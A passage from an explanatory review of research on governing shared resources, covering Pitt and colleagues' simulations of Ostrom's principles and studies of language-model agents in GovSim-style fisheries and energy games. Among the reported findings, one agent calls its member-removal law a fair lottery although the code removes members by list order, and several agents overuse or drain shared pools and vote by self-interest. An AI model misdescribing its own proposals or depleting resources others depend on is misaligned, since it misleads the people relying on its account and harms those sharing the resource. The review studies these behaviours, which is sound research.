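5. The monitor checks a sample of members and reports any who took too much.
6. The head sanctions them.
7. Sanctioned members may appeal, and the head decides. The pool then refills.

Suppose the pool holds 3,600 units and 90 members ask for some, so the ration is 40. Agent *a* asks for 50, is entitled to 40 and takes 48. If the monitor checks one member in ten, *a* has a 90% chance of not being caught. If the monitor catches *a*, its offence count and sanction level rise to 1, and it cannot make a valid demand for five rounds. The head grants an appeal if the monitor has not reported the agent in the previous 30 rounds, so a first offender who appeals should always win and have the offence removed from its record. A persistent cheat has only about a 4% chance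 of going 30 active rounds without a check.

The second recorded offence brings a suspension of 10 rounds, the third a suspension of 15, and the fourth exclusion. An agent that cheats in every round and never appeals or reforms would be excluded after about 70 rounds on average, including 40 rounds waiting for the monitor to catch it four times. If the monitor checks only one member in a hundred, exclusion takes about 430 of the simulation's 500 rounds.

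An excluded agent can never rejoin, but it can still take units, so the monitor checks outsiders too. The program deletes an outsider the first time the monitor catches it taking units. Other outsiders treat each deletion as a warning and revise their behavior.

### The test

The simulation has 120 agents, 100 of them members. A full pool holds 10,000 units. Each member asks for about 50 units in 90% of rounds, so total demand is roughly 4,500 units a round. The refill rate changes every 50 rounds. It is at most 3,500 units a round in lean periods, up to 4,500 in moderate ones and higher in good ones, so members have to hold back when it is low.

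Pitt and colleagues varied how well the agents behave. Half of the outsiders always steal. In the harder settings, half of the members may take up to 20% more than their allocation, and in the hardest one 5% of members also take more or less than they intended. Each check of an outsider uses 5 units from the pool, and each check of a member uses 50. At one check for every ten agents, monitoring the boundary uses 10 units a round and monitoring the members uses 500.

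Every principle except boundaries can be switched off. Without collective choice, an outside party resets the sharing rule every 50 rounds. Without graduated sanctions, the first detected offence leads to exclusion. Pitt and colleagues ran every setting 100 times. The last column below shows how much the agents took from the pool over the whole run, as a share of the theoretical maximum.

| Behavior of members | Principles switched on | Fate of the 100 runs | Units taken |
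|---|---|---|---|
| All comply | 1 | All dry by about round 140 | 30% |
| All comply | 1 (few boundary checks), 2 | All dry by about round 140 | 30% |
| All comply | 1–2 | A fifth last more than twice as long | 39% |
| All comply | 1–3 | All reach the end | over 99% |
| All comply | 1–4, checking 1% of members | Very few run dry | 91% |
| All comply | 1–4, checking 10% of members | All dry before round 150 | 20% |
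| Half cheat | 1–3 | All dry before round 160 | 30% |
| Half cheat | 1–4, checking 1% | About 95% dry before round 175, the rest before 410 | 37% |
| Half cheat | 1–4, checking 10% | 30% dry before round 175, none later | 65% |
| Half cheat, 5% err | 1–3 | Four-fifths dry before round 140, the rest soon after 300 | 38% |
| Half cheat, 5% err | 1–4 | Very few run dry, but far more than 50 members expelled | 50% |
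| Half cheat, 5% err | 1–5 | None run dry, and many more members stay | 77% |
| Half cheat, 5% err | 1–6 | Very few run dry, and still more members stay | 79% |

These results come from a C++ program into which Pitt and colleagues translated the axioms by hand, which they list as a limitation. Pitt and Diaconescu later wrote in *The Algorithmic Governance of Common-Pool Resources* that the axioms had run directly as a logic program in Prolog, which doesn't match the original account. Scott, Mertzani and colleagues (2024) explain in *Social Deliberation vs. Social Contracts in Self-Governing Voluntary Organisations* that such translations were made because simple Prolog versions of the Event Calculus could not handle many agents or long histories.

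### Why the pool survived

In the sixth row of the table, all the members were honest, yet checking a tenth of them in every round emptied the pool in all 100 runs. Part of the reason may be that the head shares out the pool without first setting aside the 500 units that the checks use. When half the members cheat, the same monitoring doubles the units that agents obtain. The right amount of monitoring therefore depends on how many members cheat, and the institution in the simulation has no way to measure that. For a designer who doesn't know which of the two populations she faces, the higher monitoring rate would do better on average only if she thought the half-cheating one was at least 71% likely.

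Monitoring probably works mainly by expelling members, which removes their demand, rather than by recovering stolen units. Fifty members who each take 20% too much remove about 450 extra units a round, less than the 500 that the checks use at first. Expelling those fifty also removes their legitimate demand of about 2,250 units a round. The runs with honest mistakes fit this explanation. With principles 1 to 4, the pool ran dry in 30% of runs without mistakes and in very few runs with them, presumably because the mistakes got honest members expelled too, leaving fewer agents to draw on the pool. If mistakes fall on random members and half of them are in the agent's own favour, an honest member has about a 70% chance of being expelled over 500 rounds of 10% checks.

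Graduated sanctions solve this problem, preserving the pool and keeping its members. This is the paper's best result for Ostrom's principles, but it relies on an assumption about the agents. Pitt and colleagues programmed them so that they can become more compliant after a suspension, which favors penalties that give offenders a second chance. A version in which some agents never reform would show how much of the gain depends on this assumption.

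Adding appeals helps less. Appeals keep more members in the group, but a few pools run out that lasted without them. The head sometimes grants the appeal of an agent that cheated deliberately, which makes that agent less likely to reform.

### Are the six principles necessary and sufficient?

Pitt and colleagues conclude that the principles are "necessary and sufficient conditions" for electronic institutions that last. Their results contradict a literal reading of "necessary". When all members comply, principles 1 to 3 are enough and heavy monitoring is fatal. In the hardest setting, every pool survived under principles 1 to 5, without appeals. In their discussion, they make the weaker claim that principles 4 to 6 become necessary as compliance falls, which better fits the evidence for monitoring and graduated sanctions.

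To show that a principle is necessary, one would also have to remove it while leaving the others in place. Pitt and colleagues instead added the principles in numerical order. Some combinations can't behave differently in their program because, for example, sanctions and appeals do nothing without monitoring. Of the 15 combinations that could differ, they tried six. These runs don't show whether monitoring and graduated sanctions would have saved a group that had no vote.

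In the test of collective choice, members vote on the sharing rule in every round, while the outside party that replaces them sets it by the same method but only every 50 rounds. The members may do better only because they decide 50 times as often. Voting also uses no resources in the simulation, and nearly all members prefer the queue when the pool is full and the ration when it isn't, so they have little to disagree about. An outside controller that checked the pool in every round might have done just as well.

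The claim that the principles are sufficient is harder to defend, because it covers only the dangers that Pitt and colleagues included. In their program, the monitor checks only a sample, but it always sees correctly what an agent took and reports it truthfully. The head applies the rules as written. Unlike the idle monitor in Axelrod's game, this one has no interests of its own, and the resources for its checks come from the pool. No agent bribes the monitor, joins with others to vote for lax checks or returns under a new name after exclusion. Pitt and colleagues also chose refill rates that avoid both constant plenty and permanent crisis.

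*Governance by Design* (2026), which proposes institutions for agents across the internet, raises a different objection. It argues that even a society with all eight principles would lack ways to certify what agents can do, govern investment, and pass on shared behavior and values. The argument is theoretical, and these functions go well beyond managing a shared resource, but it is a fair warning against treating a test on one such resource as a test of agent societies in general.

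### Pools that the agents fill themselves

The pool in these experiments refills on its own. In a network of sensors that share battery power, the members have to supply the resource, and they can cheat by contributing too little. Economists study this problem with the linear public goods game. Suppose ten agents hold one unit each. A unit is worth 1 to an agent that keeps it, or 0.2 to each of the ten agents if it goes into the pool. If all ten contribute, each earns 2, and if none do, each earns 1. An agent that keeps its unit while the other nine contribute earns 2.8.

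Pitt and colleagues report that, in a companion study of this problem, institutions built on Ostrom's principles withstood populations initially inclined to free-ride and came close to the result of an ideal central controller with perfectly obedient agents. Pitt and Schaumeier (2012), in *Provision and Appropriation of Common-Pool Resources without Full Disclosure*, then studied agents whose internal states nobody can check.

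Pitt and Mertzani (2024), in *Sustainability*, a lecture for a summer school, describe a richer version of the game. In each round an agent has *g* units and needs *q*, which is always more than *g*. It can exaggerate its need, contribute less than it has or take more than its allocation. If it ends the round with *R* units, its payoff is

*aR* − *c*(*q* − *R*) when *R* is below *q*, and *aq* + *b*(*R* − *q*) otherwise, with *a* > *c* > *b*.

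An extra unit is worth the same amount, *a* + *c*, to every agent whose need is not yet met. Pooling therefore cannot raise the group's total payoff in a round, because every agent could already use all of its own units. It can only change who has enough in which round, so the sharing rule matters a great deal.

### Fairness over many rounds

Pitt and Diaconescu point out that a designer cannot count on agents to vote for fair rules, because such programs have no notion of fairness. Pitt, Dídac Busquets and Sam Macbeth borrowed a notion of fairness from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who listed seven grounds on which people claim a share, such as need, effort and contribution. Rescher thought that each was inadequate alone and proposed weighing the claims that are legitimate in a given situation.

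*Distributive Justice* (Pitt and Mertzani, 2024), another lecture in the series, shows how this works in a program. The program ranks the agents on each claim and gives the most points to the agent with the strongest case. Suppose there are three agents and three claims of equal weight. Agent *a* gets 3, 1 and 1 points, *b* gets 1, 3 and 2, and *c* gets 2, 2 and 3. Their totals are 5, 6 and 7, so the program meets *c*'s request in full, then *b*'s, and *a*'s only if enough remains. The agents then vote on the claims. Each prefers the claims on which it ranked highest, and claims with above-average support gain weight for the next round.

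The researchers compared this method with rationing, random allocation and fixed weights. Only the self-adjusting version kept the system going and benefited the agents that complied. Allocations were quite unequal in individual rounds, because the agents at the front of the queue got everything, but the totals over many rounds were very even. An agent's record of compliance is one of the claims that determine its place in the queue, so agents that cheat move down and the sharing rule also acts as a penalty. This seems an improvement on the 2012 design, in which an agent's record affected its allocation only through suspension and exclusion.

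### Larger systems and the cost of deciding

The two principles the 2012 paper left out, the seventh and eighth, have proved harder to program. In their lecture on sustainability, Pitt and Mertzani treat the eighth as a matter of structure and the seventh as a constraint on that structure, since a local body inside a larger one needs some protection from being overruled. They illustrate the problem of scale with rice farming in Bali. If neighbouring farmers plant at different times, they can share scarce water, but pests move from field to field. If everyone plants together, the pests starve in the fallow season, but the water runs short. Water temples coordinated planting for groups of intermediate size, and yields were highest at that scale. Pitt and Diaconescu propose nested institutions in which each unit runs its own affairs and also serves a larger one, but they leave open what happens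 when an agent belongs to two communities with incompatible ideas of fairness.

Letting agents change the rules raises a logical problem too. Pitt and Mertzani cite the philosopher Peter Suber, who argued that a system with unlimited power to amend its own rules will end in paradox. They give a small Prolog program with two ways to prove the same statement, one of which deletes a fact that the other needs. The statement comes out true or false depending on which the computer tries first. Two agents in a group could similarly reach different conclusions if they applied the same rules in a different order.

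Scott and colleagues study the resources that voting uses, which the 2012 test left out. In their simulation, groups of agents share a large bicycle, pedal it towards boxes of energy and try to escape a threat that pursues them. Because debating every choice of box takes time and communication, they propose that each group agree on rules in advance, such as "consider only boxes within 1,000 units", and store them as rows of numbers that a server can check quickly.

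Scott and colleagues tested whether agents should be able to change such a rule. Agents with less than half their maximum energy proposed widening the radius by 5%, and the others proposed narrowing it. With 2.5 boxes per agent, agents survived about 80 rounds on average when they could change the rule and about 40 when it was fixed. But the fixed radius was evidently too small once agents had emptied the nearby boxes, and a larger one might have removed much of the difference. Scott and colleagues left the comparison between constant debate and rules agreed in advance for future work.

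## Language-model agents sharing a simulated fishery

In the simulations by Pitt and colleagues, a programmer set how often the agents cheated, but an agent driven by a large language model has no such setting. It reads a description of its situation in ordinary English and replies with a number of fish, so researchers have to run it to learn how much it takes. Much of this work builds on GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*.

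### Five fishers and 100 tons

Five agents, each running on a copy of the same model, share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Every month each agent privately chooses a catch. The program carries out all five choices at once and publishes them, and then the agents talk. The fish left in the lake double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses. Otherwise the run stops after 12 months. The instructions explain these rules without encouraging the agents to be generous or greedy. Piatti and colleagues also wrote two versions with the same arithmetic, one with sheep on a pasture and one with factories polluting a river.

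Because the remaining fish double each month, the group can catch half the stock every month and find it restored. With a full lake that is 50 tons, or 10 per agent, so each agent catches 120 tons over 12 months. If one agent instead takes 20 tons a month while the other four keep to 10, the first catch of 60 leaves 40 tons, which double to 80, and the second leaves 20, which double to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 tons and empty the lake. The greedy agent ends up with at most 60 tons, half of what it would have caught by taking 10 a month.

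If the agent takes 20 tons only once, in the first month, the lake starts the second month at 80. The group can refill it by catching 6 tons each that month, which leaves 50 to double. That agent then finishes the year with 126 tons and the others with 116, compared with 120 each if no one had overfished. So constant overfishing greatly reduces even a selfish agent's catch, but a short burst increases it if the others cut back to compensate. GovSim has no fines to take away the 6 extra tons. It publishes every catch, which gives the agents free and perfect monitoring (Ostrom's fourth principle), but they have to do the rest of the governing by talking.

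### What the models of 2024 did

Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five in each version of the game, and counted a run as a survival if it lasted all 12 months.

| Model | Runs that survived | Average months survived | Average take per agent (120 is ideal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 9.3 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 6.9 | 59 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 of 15 | 6.6 | 62 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 | 4.5 | 36 |
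| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 | 32 |
| Eight smaller or older models | none | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20 to 24 |

The models in the last row typically took everything in the first month, 20 units each. With 15 runs per model, the margins of error are wide, and the top three could easily rank differently if the tests were repeated.

For the four models that survived most often, Piatti and colleagues then removed the discussion. Agents that couldn't talk overused the resource by 22%. This agrees with Ostrom's laboratory results, though the conversations differed. Her players scolded suspected cheats, while in GovSim only 1% of what the agents said fell into the category that included excuses and punishment. Another 54% was negotiation and 45% was sharing information. GPT-4-turbo did the sorting, and a human annotator agreed with its labels 72% of the time. The agents mostly agreed on a limit at or below the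 sustainable one, and an agent that had caught more than the others tended to avoid the subject.

A second change drew on universalization, the moral test of asking "What if everybody does that?". Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. Survival rose by four months on average and each agent's take by 29 units. However, the stated amount was the sustainable limit, so agents no longer had to calculate it, which may have been what they had trouble doing. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a harvest alone, even the best chose a sustainable one at most 30% of the time, and scores on this test accounted for 92% of the variation in survival between models. This doesn't prove that calculation was the obstacle, because better models are better at most things. But *Bosses,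 Kings, and the Commons* (2026), a study of groups in which one agent may seize the rest of the pool, cites similar evidence from Nguyen and colleagues, whose agents managed a commons better when they explicitly considered future consequences.

The last experiment concerns Ostrom's first principle, clear boundaries. Four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months, and then a newcomer joined with instructions to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The group could not keep it out. The share of runs in which the fishery survived fell from 53% to 33%, and the average take fell from 66 to 35. In some runs the four persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

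### A shared reserve with nobody talking

More recent models still fail when they cannot communicate. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, put four copies of one model in charge of four electricity users who share a reserve. Each user has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare by day and needs 10 at night, so the four together are short by 11. They can draw on the reserve, switch off some of their demand, or buy from the grid at a higher cost. The reserve holds 60 kWh and starts at 30. A reserve of *S* refills each day by

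*rS*(1 − *S*/60),

which is greatest when the reserve is half full and zero when it is empty.

Only the growth rate *r* differed between the four settings, so the largest possible refill was 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh a day. In the first two settings, the agents can cover their whole shortfall indefinitely. In the harshest, they must together save 1.83 kWh a night, less than 5% of their demand. If they save nothing, the reserve falls to 28.2 kWh after the first night and 22.2 kWh after the fourth, and runs out on the tenth, according to a simplified calculation that ignores wear on the storage. The decline speeds up because a lower reserve refills more slowly.

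The instructions told each agent to keep its own service going throughout the run. They also said that the reserve was finite and shared, and that heavy use could reduce its future capacity. The agents could not see one another's draws and did not know that the run would last 24 rounds. The table shows the reserve gap, which is how far the reserve was, on average, below the level at which it refills fastest, as a fraction of that level. Each model figure is an average over ten runs.

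| Who manages the reserve | Largest refill 13.75 | 11 | 10 | 9.17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Computed planner acting for all four | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Computed selfish players, patient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Computed selfish players, impatient | 0 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.582 |

The planner's path shows that the agents could have avoided the damage. The two rows of selfish players differ only in how much they value the future. Patient players value each round at 95% of the one before, so a kWh ten rounds away is worth 60% of one today. For impatient players the figures are 90% and 35%. Selfish players preserve the reserve if they are patient enough, but the language models resembled the impatient ones. In the harshest setting, 29 of the 30 runs ended with the reserve practically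 empty, and more than nine-tenths of the grid purchases came in the second half of the run.

The agents did worse than self-interest required, which makes the result more troubling than Hardin's pasture in one respect. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues can't say why, because poor planning, a weak grasp of how the reserve refills and a failure to coordinate would all look the same in their data. With higher reasoning effort, Gemini's gap in the harshest setting fell from 0.455 to 0.102, but GPT's and Grok's did not improve. The planner and the selfish players are approximations, because the researchers searched only policies that contribute, save and draw a constant fraction in every round.

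### Groups of up to 256

Running hundreds of language models through every round of a game is expensive. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoided this cost by asking each model once for a strategy in words, then having the same model turn it into code that plays the game. A group of 256 therefore costs little more to run than a group of four, and an operator can read the strategy before using it. Willis and colleagues collected 9,216 strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, half prompted with words such as "prosocial" and half with words such as "selfish".

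One of the three games models a common-pool resource. In a group of *n*, an agent that holds back takes 1/(2*n*) of the stock, and one that doesn't takes twice that. Whatever remains regrows, so the stock stays full if everyone holds back, but nothing is left if everyone takes double even once.

Under these formulas, an agent gains more from greed in a larger group. If one agent takes double in all 20 rounds while the others always hold back, the stock in a group of four shrinks to less than half, and the greedy agent earns only about 15% more than it would have by cooperating. In a group of 256 it earns 99% more, because its extra take is only a 512th of the stock. The damage a greedy agent does to its own later catches therefore limits greed to some extent in a small group, but hardly at all in a large one.

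Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who copy the model and attitude of users who earn more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total earnings were low. The agents were anonymous, could not talk, and saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, so they could not single out an offender. Ostrom's human groups also overused the pool under these conditions. The researchers describe such a population as being pulled toward this outcome, but they do not predict how fast it would get there.

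### Adding one institution at a time

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tests collective choice, the third principle. Ten agents fish a lake without being told how their payoffs work, so they must infer this from experience. An agent that earns too little starves, which also ends the run. At the end of each round, every agent proposes a one-sentence norm, the group votes, and the program announces the winner to everyone. Agents can also see how well some of the others are doing and imitate them. The researchers switched norm voting and imitation on and off for three models.

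Groups that could neither vote nor imitate survived 16.2 rounds on average, and groups that could only imitate survived 17.6. Groups that could only vote lasted 27.1 rounds, longer than the average of 21.0 across all versions. Voting helped most when the agents started with selfish instructions (38.2 rounds), perhaps because imitation in such groups spreads the habits of whoever just caught the most. The benefit also depended on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds, while groups using the other two models averaged 32.3.

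The same study includes punishment, which relates to Ostrom's fourth and fifth principles. In a version with simple programmed agents, which could give up some of their own payoff to punish anyone who exceeded the group's limit, cooperation fell quickly after the researchers switched punishment off at round 15. The language-model agents could punish throughout, so their results don't show what punishment contributed. The penalty was also a fixed amount, unlike the graduated penalties that Ostrom found in lasting commons. In a study of sanctions in a public-goods game by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, the models that free-rode were often those trained for step-by-step reasoning.

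The most systematic comparison, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses smaller games. Six models played four social dilemmas with two or three players each, first without any institution and then with one added. With repetition, the same partners meet again and remember the last three rounds. With reputation, partners change, but each player sees the new partner's record. A mediator is a program with a published plan that plays for anyone who delegates to it. A contract sets payments between players that depend on what each does. The agents propose the mediators and contracts and vote on which to use.

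A contract can remove the dilemma. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns 0. Suppose the players agree that a lone defector pays the cooperator 2. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0, so each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does.

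In the table below, 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows what happens after models that earn more have spread through the population. Tewolde and colleagues did not set out to test Ostrom's principles, and the matches in the second column are approximate.

| Institution added | Nearest design principle | Result with mixed models | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
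| None | | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 4, users watch one another | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 4, monitoring | 0.32 | |
| Reputation, also the records of past partners | 4, monitoring | 0.23 | |
| Mediator | 3, users choose the rules | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 3, and part of 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

All of these can in theory sustain full cooperation among rational players, so the differences come from how the models used them. Reputation did worst. The models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, which defeats the purpose of keeping records. Contracts and mediators did best, but the game enforces both automatically and at no cost, whereas in a real commons someone has to collect the payment. The last column is still encouraging compared with the results of Willis and colleagues, where selection pushed anonymous groups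 towards selfishness. Here it pushed the models towards cooperation, because cooperating had come to pay better.

Other studies add more than one institution at once. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) lets agents elect leaders, and *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets them write and vote on laws that the program carries out.

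### Copies, familiar games and wording

In most of these experiments, the agents are a few copies of one model. Copies that read the same text tend to reach the same answer. This can help in a fishery, where an equal split is the obvious answer, but it can also lead all of them to overfish. Agents sharing a real resource would belong to different companies and run on different software. Tewolde and colleagues tested different models together, but only in games of two or three players. Willis and colleagues mixed models in large groups, but their agents were fixed programs that never talked to each other.

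The models may also have learned these games in training. Gupta and colleagues hid the payoffs because they argue that a model may otherwise repeat a strategy from its training text instead of working one out. Tewolde and colleagues got their best results in the Prisoner's Dilemma and suspect that its fame is part of the reason. GovSim's code and prompts have been public since 2024, so later models may have been trained on them. This possibility mostly casts doubt on the good results. The energy agents had presumably learned about the tragedy of the commons in training, and their instructions warned them about heavy use, yet they drained the reserve.

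Small changes to the prompt can also affect the results. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, ran GovSim with added sentences about how the agents regarded, trusted or influenced one another. Agents generally preserved the resource better when the prompt described friendly relations than when it described hostile ones, and the difference was clear in 10 of 12 comparisons among three-agent groups. Describing relations as neutral gave different results from not mentioning them. Whether agents did better with friendly wording than with no mention of relations depended on the model.

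Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, changed only the steps that agents reason through before they act. In GovSim runs without discussion, agents that first predicted what the others would do gained 207 in total. Agents with the same information that instead used their assigned roles and the state of the resource to work out who should do what gained 400. A designer could exploit this, but it also means that a single GovSim score is weak evidence of how a model will behave under someone else's instructions.

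The 2024 models are now out of date, but newer models have not improved in every respect. In the single-round games of Tewolde and colleagues, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, while newer models nearly always defected. When a mediator was available, however, GPT-4o scored 0.24, against 0.87 for Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched on. Newer models seem to need institutions more than older ones did and to use them better. The evidence comes from a handful of models, many small and run at low reasoning effort to save money, so the strongest systems may behave differently.

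## Agents that write and vote on their own laws

Gupta and colleagues let their fishing agents vote on norms, but the norms were only sentences that any agent could ignore. Ostrom's third principle concerns binding rules that the people bound by them can change. Gregory Rehm of Meta came closer to testing it in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, a September 2026 preprint. In GovSim-SelfGovern, his version of the GovSim fishery, agents write laws as short Python programs and vote on them, and the game enforces the ones that pass. In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), agents propose laws and score points when others vote for them, but no program enforces the laws.

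### Three lakes

Five agents, all copies of one model, fish for up to 12 rounds. As in the original game, the remaining fish double between rounds, so the group can take half of a full lake every round without depleting it. Rehm added a need to eat, which uses 7 units per agent each round. If an agent catches less, the difference comes out of its savings, and if those run out, it starves and leaves the game for good.

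The three settings differ only in the lake's capacity, which stays at 100 in the first and falls by up to 15 a round in the others. The catches below are for a group that always takes half of the capacity.

| Setting | Capacity | Catch per round once capacity settles | Catch over 12 rounds | Five agents need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for all | 100 | 50 | 600 | 420 |
| Just enough | falls to 65 | 32.5 | 420 | 420 |
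| Too little | falls to 56 | 28 | 379.5 | 420 |

In the second setting, the agents must save their surplus from the first two rounds, 22.5 units, to cover a shortfall of 2.5 in each of the last nine. In the third, the shortfall is 7 a round, and the same savings last about three rounds. Four agents need only 28 units a round, exactly what the shrunken lake yields, so the group can keep four members alive if it removes one in time. To keep all five, it needs resources from outside the lake.

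Rehm used eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba's Qwen family and Mistral. Each model played each setting five times with laws and five times without, for 40 runs of each kind per setting. Agents without laws could still talk.

### From proposal to law

After each harvest the agents talk, and each may propose one law. A law can change an agent's catch limit, savings or membership, the common treasury, the maximum size of the group, or the penalty for exceeding a limit. In one run of the harshest setting, with copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an agent called Luke proposed a cap on the population. Shortened, it works like this:

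```python
def population_cap(world):
    half = world.capacity / 2
    if world.stock < half:
        room = (world.stock - half / 2) / world.poverty_line
        keep = max(1, int(room))
        members = [a for a in world.agents if a.active]
        members.sort(key=lambda a: a.rounds_active)
        for a in members[keep:]:
            a.active = False
    return world
```

The poverty line is the 7 units an agent needs. At a capacity of 56, the law does nothing until the stock drops below 28. It then sets aside 14 units and keeps as many members as the rest can feed, which is always one because fewer than 14 units are left. Keeping only one makes sense, since two agents would together eat 14 units a round, which would just hold a stock of 28 steady and would run down a smaller one. Luke described the selection as a fair lottery, but the code sorts members by how long they have been in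 the game. All five had been there from the start, so the law keeps whoever is first in the program's list.

Before the vote, a checker ran the law on a copy of the game. It rejects laws that create resources from nothing, overdraw the treasury, set a catch limit too low to live on or remove everyone. An agent whose law is rejected sees the error and gets two chances to repair it. Luke's law passed the check. The ballot gave voters a one-sentence summary, written by the same model, and a list of effects, but not the code. The list showed that Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke himself would leave. The law passed by three votes to two, and three of the four members it removed voted for it.

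An enacted law runs again at the start of every later round until the group repeals or amends it. Rehm's main measure is the share of runs that last all 12 rounds without starvation. Luke's game counts as a success on this measure, although the group voted out four of its five members.

### Laws helped where there was plenty

| Setting | No starvation, without laws | No starvation, with laws | Average members left, without laws | With laws |
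|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for all | 52.5% | 75.0% | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Just enough | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Too little | 0% | 2.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the first row shows a sizeable gain, and that gain is uncertain. Rehm paired each run that had laws with a run that had none, using the same starting seed. In 12 pairs only the run with laws succeeded, and in 3 pairs only the run without laws did. If laws made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur 3.5% of the time (p = .035). But he made six such comparisons, two measures in each of three settings, which makes it more likely that one would look good by luck. Correcting for this raises p to .211.

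The gain also varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes in five runs to four, nearly half of the overall improvement, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one. Mistral Large 3 never succeeded, with or without laws. Without laws, its groups never took more than the lake could replace, yet more than three of their five members starved on average, so the agents must have been catching less than they needed while fish remained.

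Some experiments with people show larger gains from voting. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser and colleagues, 2014) used a game similar to the fishery. Five players could each take up to 20 of 100 units, and the pool refilled for the next group if they took no more than half (Harvard Gazette, 2014). When players voted on how much to take and the median vote bound everyone, all 20 pools lasted. In *Collective Choice in the Commons* (Walker and colleagues, 2000), people proposed rules for sharing a common-pool resource and voted on them. Both majority and unanimous voting made groups substantially more efficient.

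It is less clear that choosing the rule helps. *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons*, which Ostrom co-wrote, found no significant difference between rules that participants chose and rules that the experimenters imposed. Any sensible binding limit might have worked as well for the agents in the first setting. Rehm's design can't rule this out, because the experimenter didn't impose a good rule in any of his versions.

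### Voting down removals

Across the three settings, the agents put 2,171 valid proposals to a vote and passed 531 of them.

| Kind of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare payments | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with a member named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal that depends on a condition not yet met | 4.5% | 7.1% |

The agents drafted laws to remove members but then voted against them, and Rehm concludes that the vote is the bottleneck. The 1.6% overstates the mistake, though, because about two-thirds of those bills came from the first two settings, where all five could have lived. In the harshest setting, where someone had to leave, 2 of 118 passed. Some of the opposition was reasonable even there, because 91 of the 118 bills would have removed two or more members at once, when one early departure would have been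 enough.

Self-interest also explains part of it. Members whom a bill would remove voted for it 6% of the time, and members it would spare only 18%. Nearly all removal bills (98%) set a general criterion, such as the order of the list, instead of naming anyone in the code, so the agents who proposed them learned from the dry run whom their bill would remove. With ordinary reasoning, these agents voted for their own bill 66% of the time if it would remove only others and 19% if it would remove them.

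### A treasury, more reasoning or a single ruler

Rehm tested three versions of the harshest setting. In one, the group started with 100 units in its treasury. In another, the models could reason at length before proposing and voting. In the third, a single agent could enact any valid law without a vote, and the checker rejected any law that would remove that agent. The last column is calculated from his averages.

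| Version of the harshest setting | No starvation | Members left in runs that reached the end |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2.5% | 1.8 |
| Majority vote with a treasury of 100 | 27.5% | 4.3 |
| Majority vote with extended reasoning | 27.5% | 2.2 |
| Single ruler | 15.0% | 1.7 |

The treasury and the extra reasoning produced the same success rate in opposite ways. The treasury held more than twice the lake's shortfall, so the agents could feed everyone, and they almost stopped proposing to remove members. Ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. But the agents had to pass a law to pay the money out, and 29 of the 40 groups still failed. GPT-5.4 Nano never proposed a law. In one game, Mistral Small 4 passed a welfare law that credited poor members without debiting the treasury. The checker missed the error because nobody was poor when it ran the law, and the game then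 cancelled the payments whenever they came due.

With extended reasoning, all eleven successful groups removed members. Rehm attributes this to more removal bills and a higher chance of passing them, but the number of removal bills rose only from 147 to 156, while the number that passed rose from 5 to 47. GPT-5.4 Nano accounts for 29 of those 47, and it had proposed no removals without extended reasoning. On separate test ballots with identical text, reasoning raised approval of a removal under scarcity and slightly lowered it under abundance, where a removal saves nobody. This suggests the models were working out when a removal was necessary.

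The single ruler enacted all 32 of its removal bills, so the vote was not the only obstacle. Four of its six successes came from one model, Qwen 3.5 122B, and the improvement over majority vote could be chance (p = .062). Rulers running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and the two GPT models never proposed a removal. Rulers also passed fewer laws per game than ordinary majorities (3.3 against 3.7), and far fewer than majorities with extended reasoning (10.6). Rehm did not test a ruler with extended reasoning, which would show whether one-agent rule or the lack of lawmaking held these groups back.

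### What the voters saw

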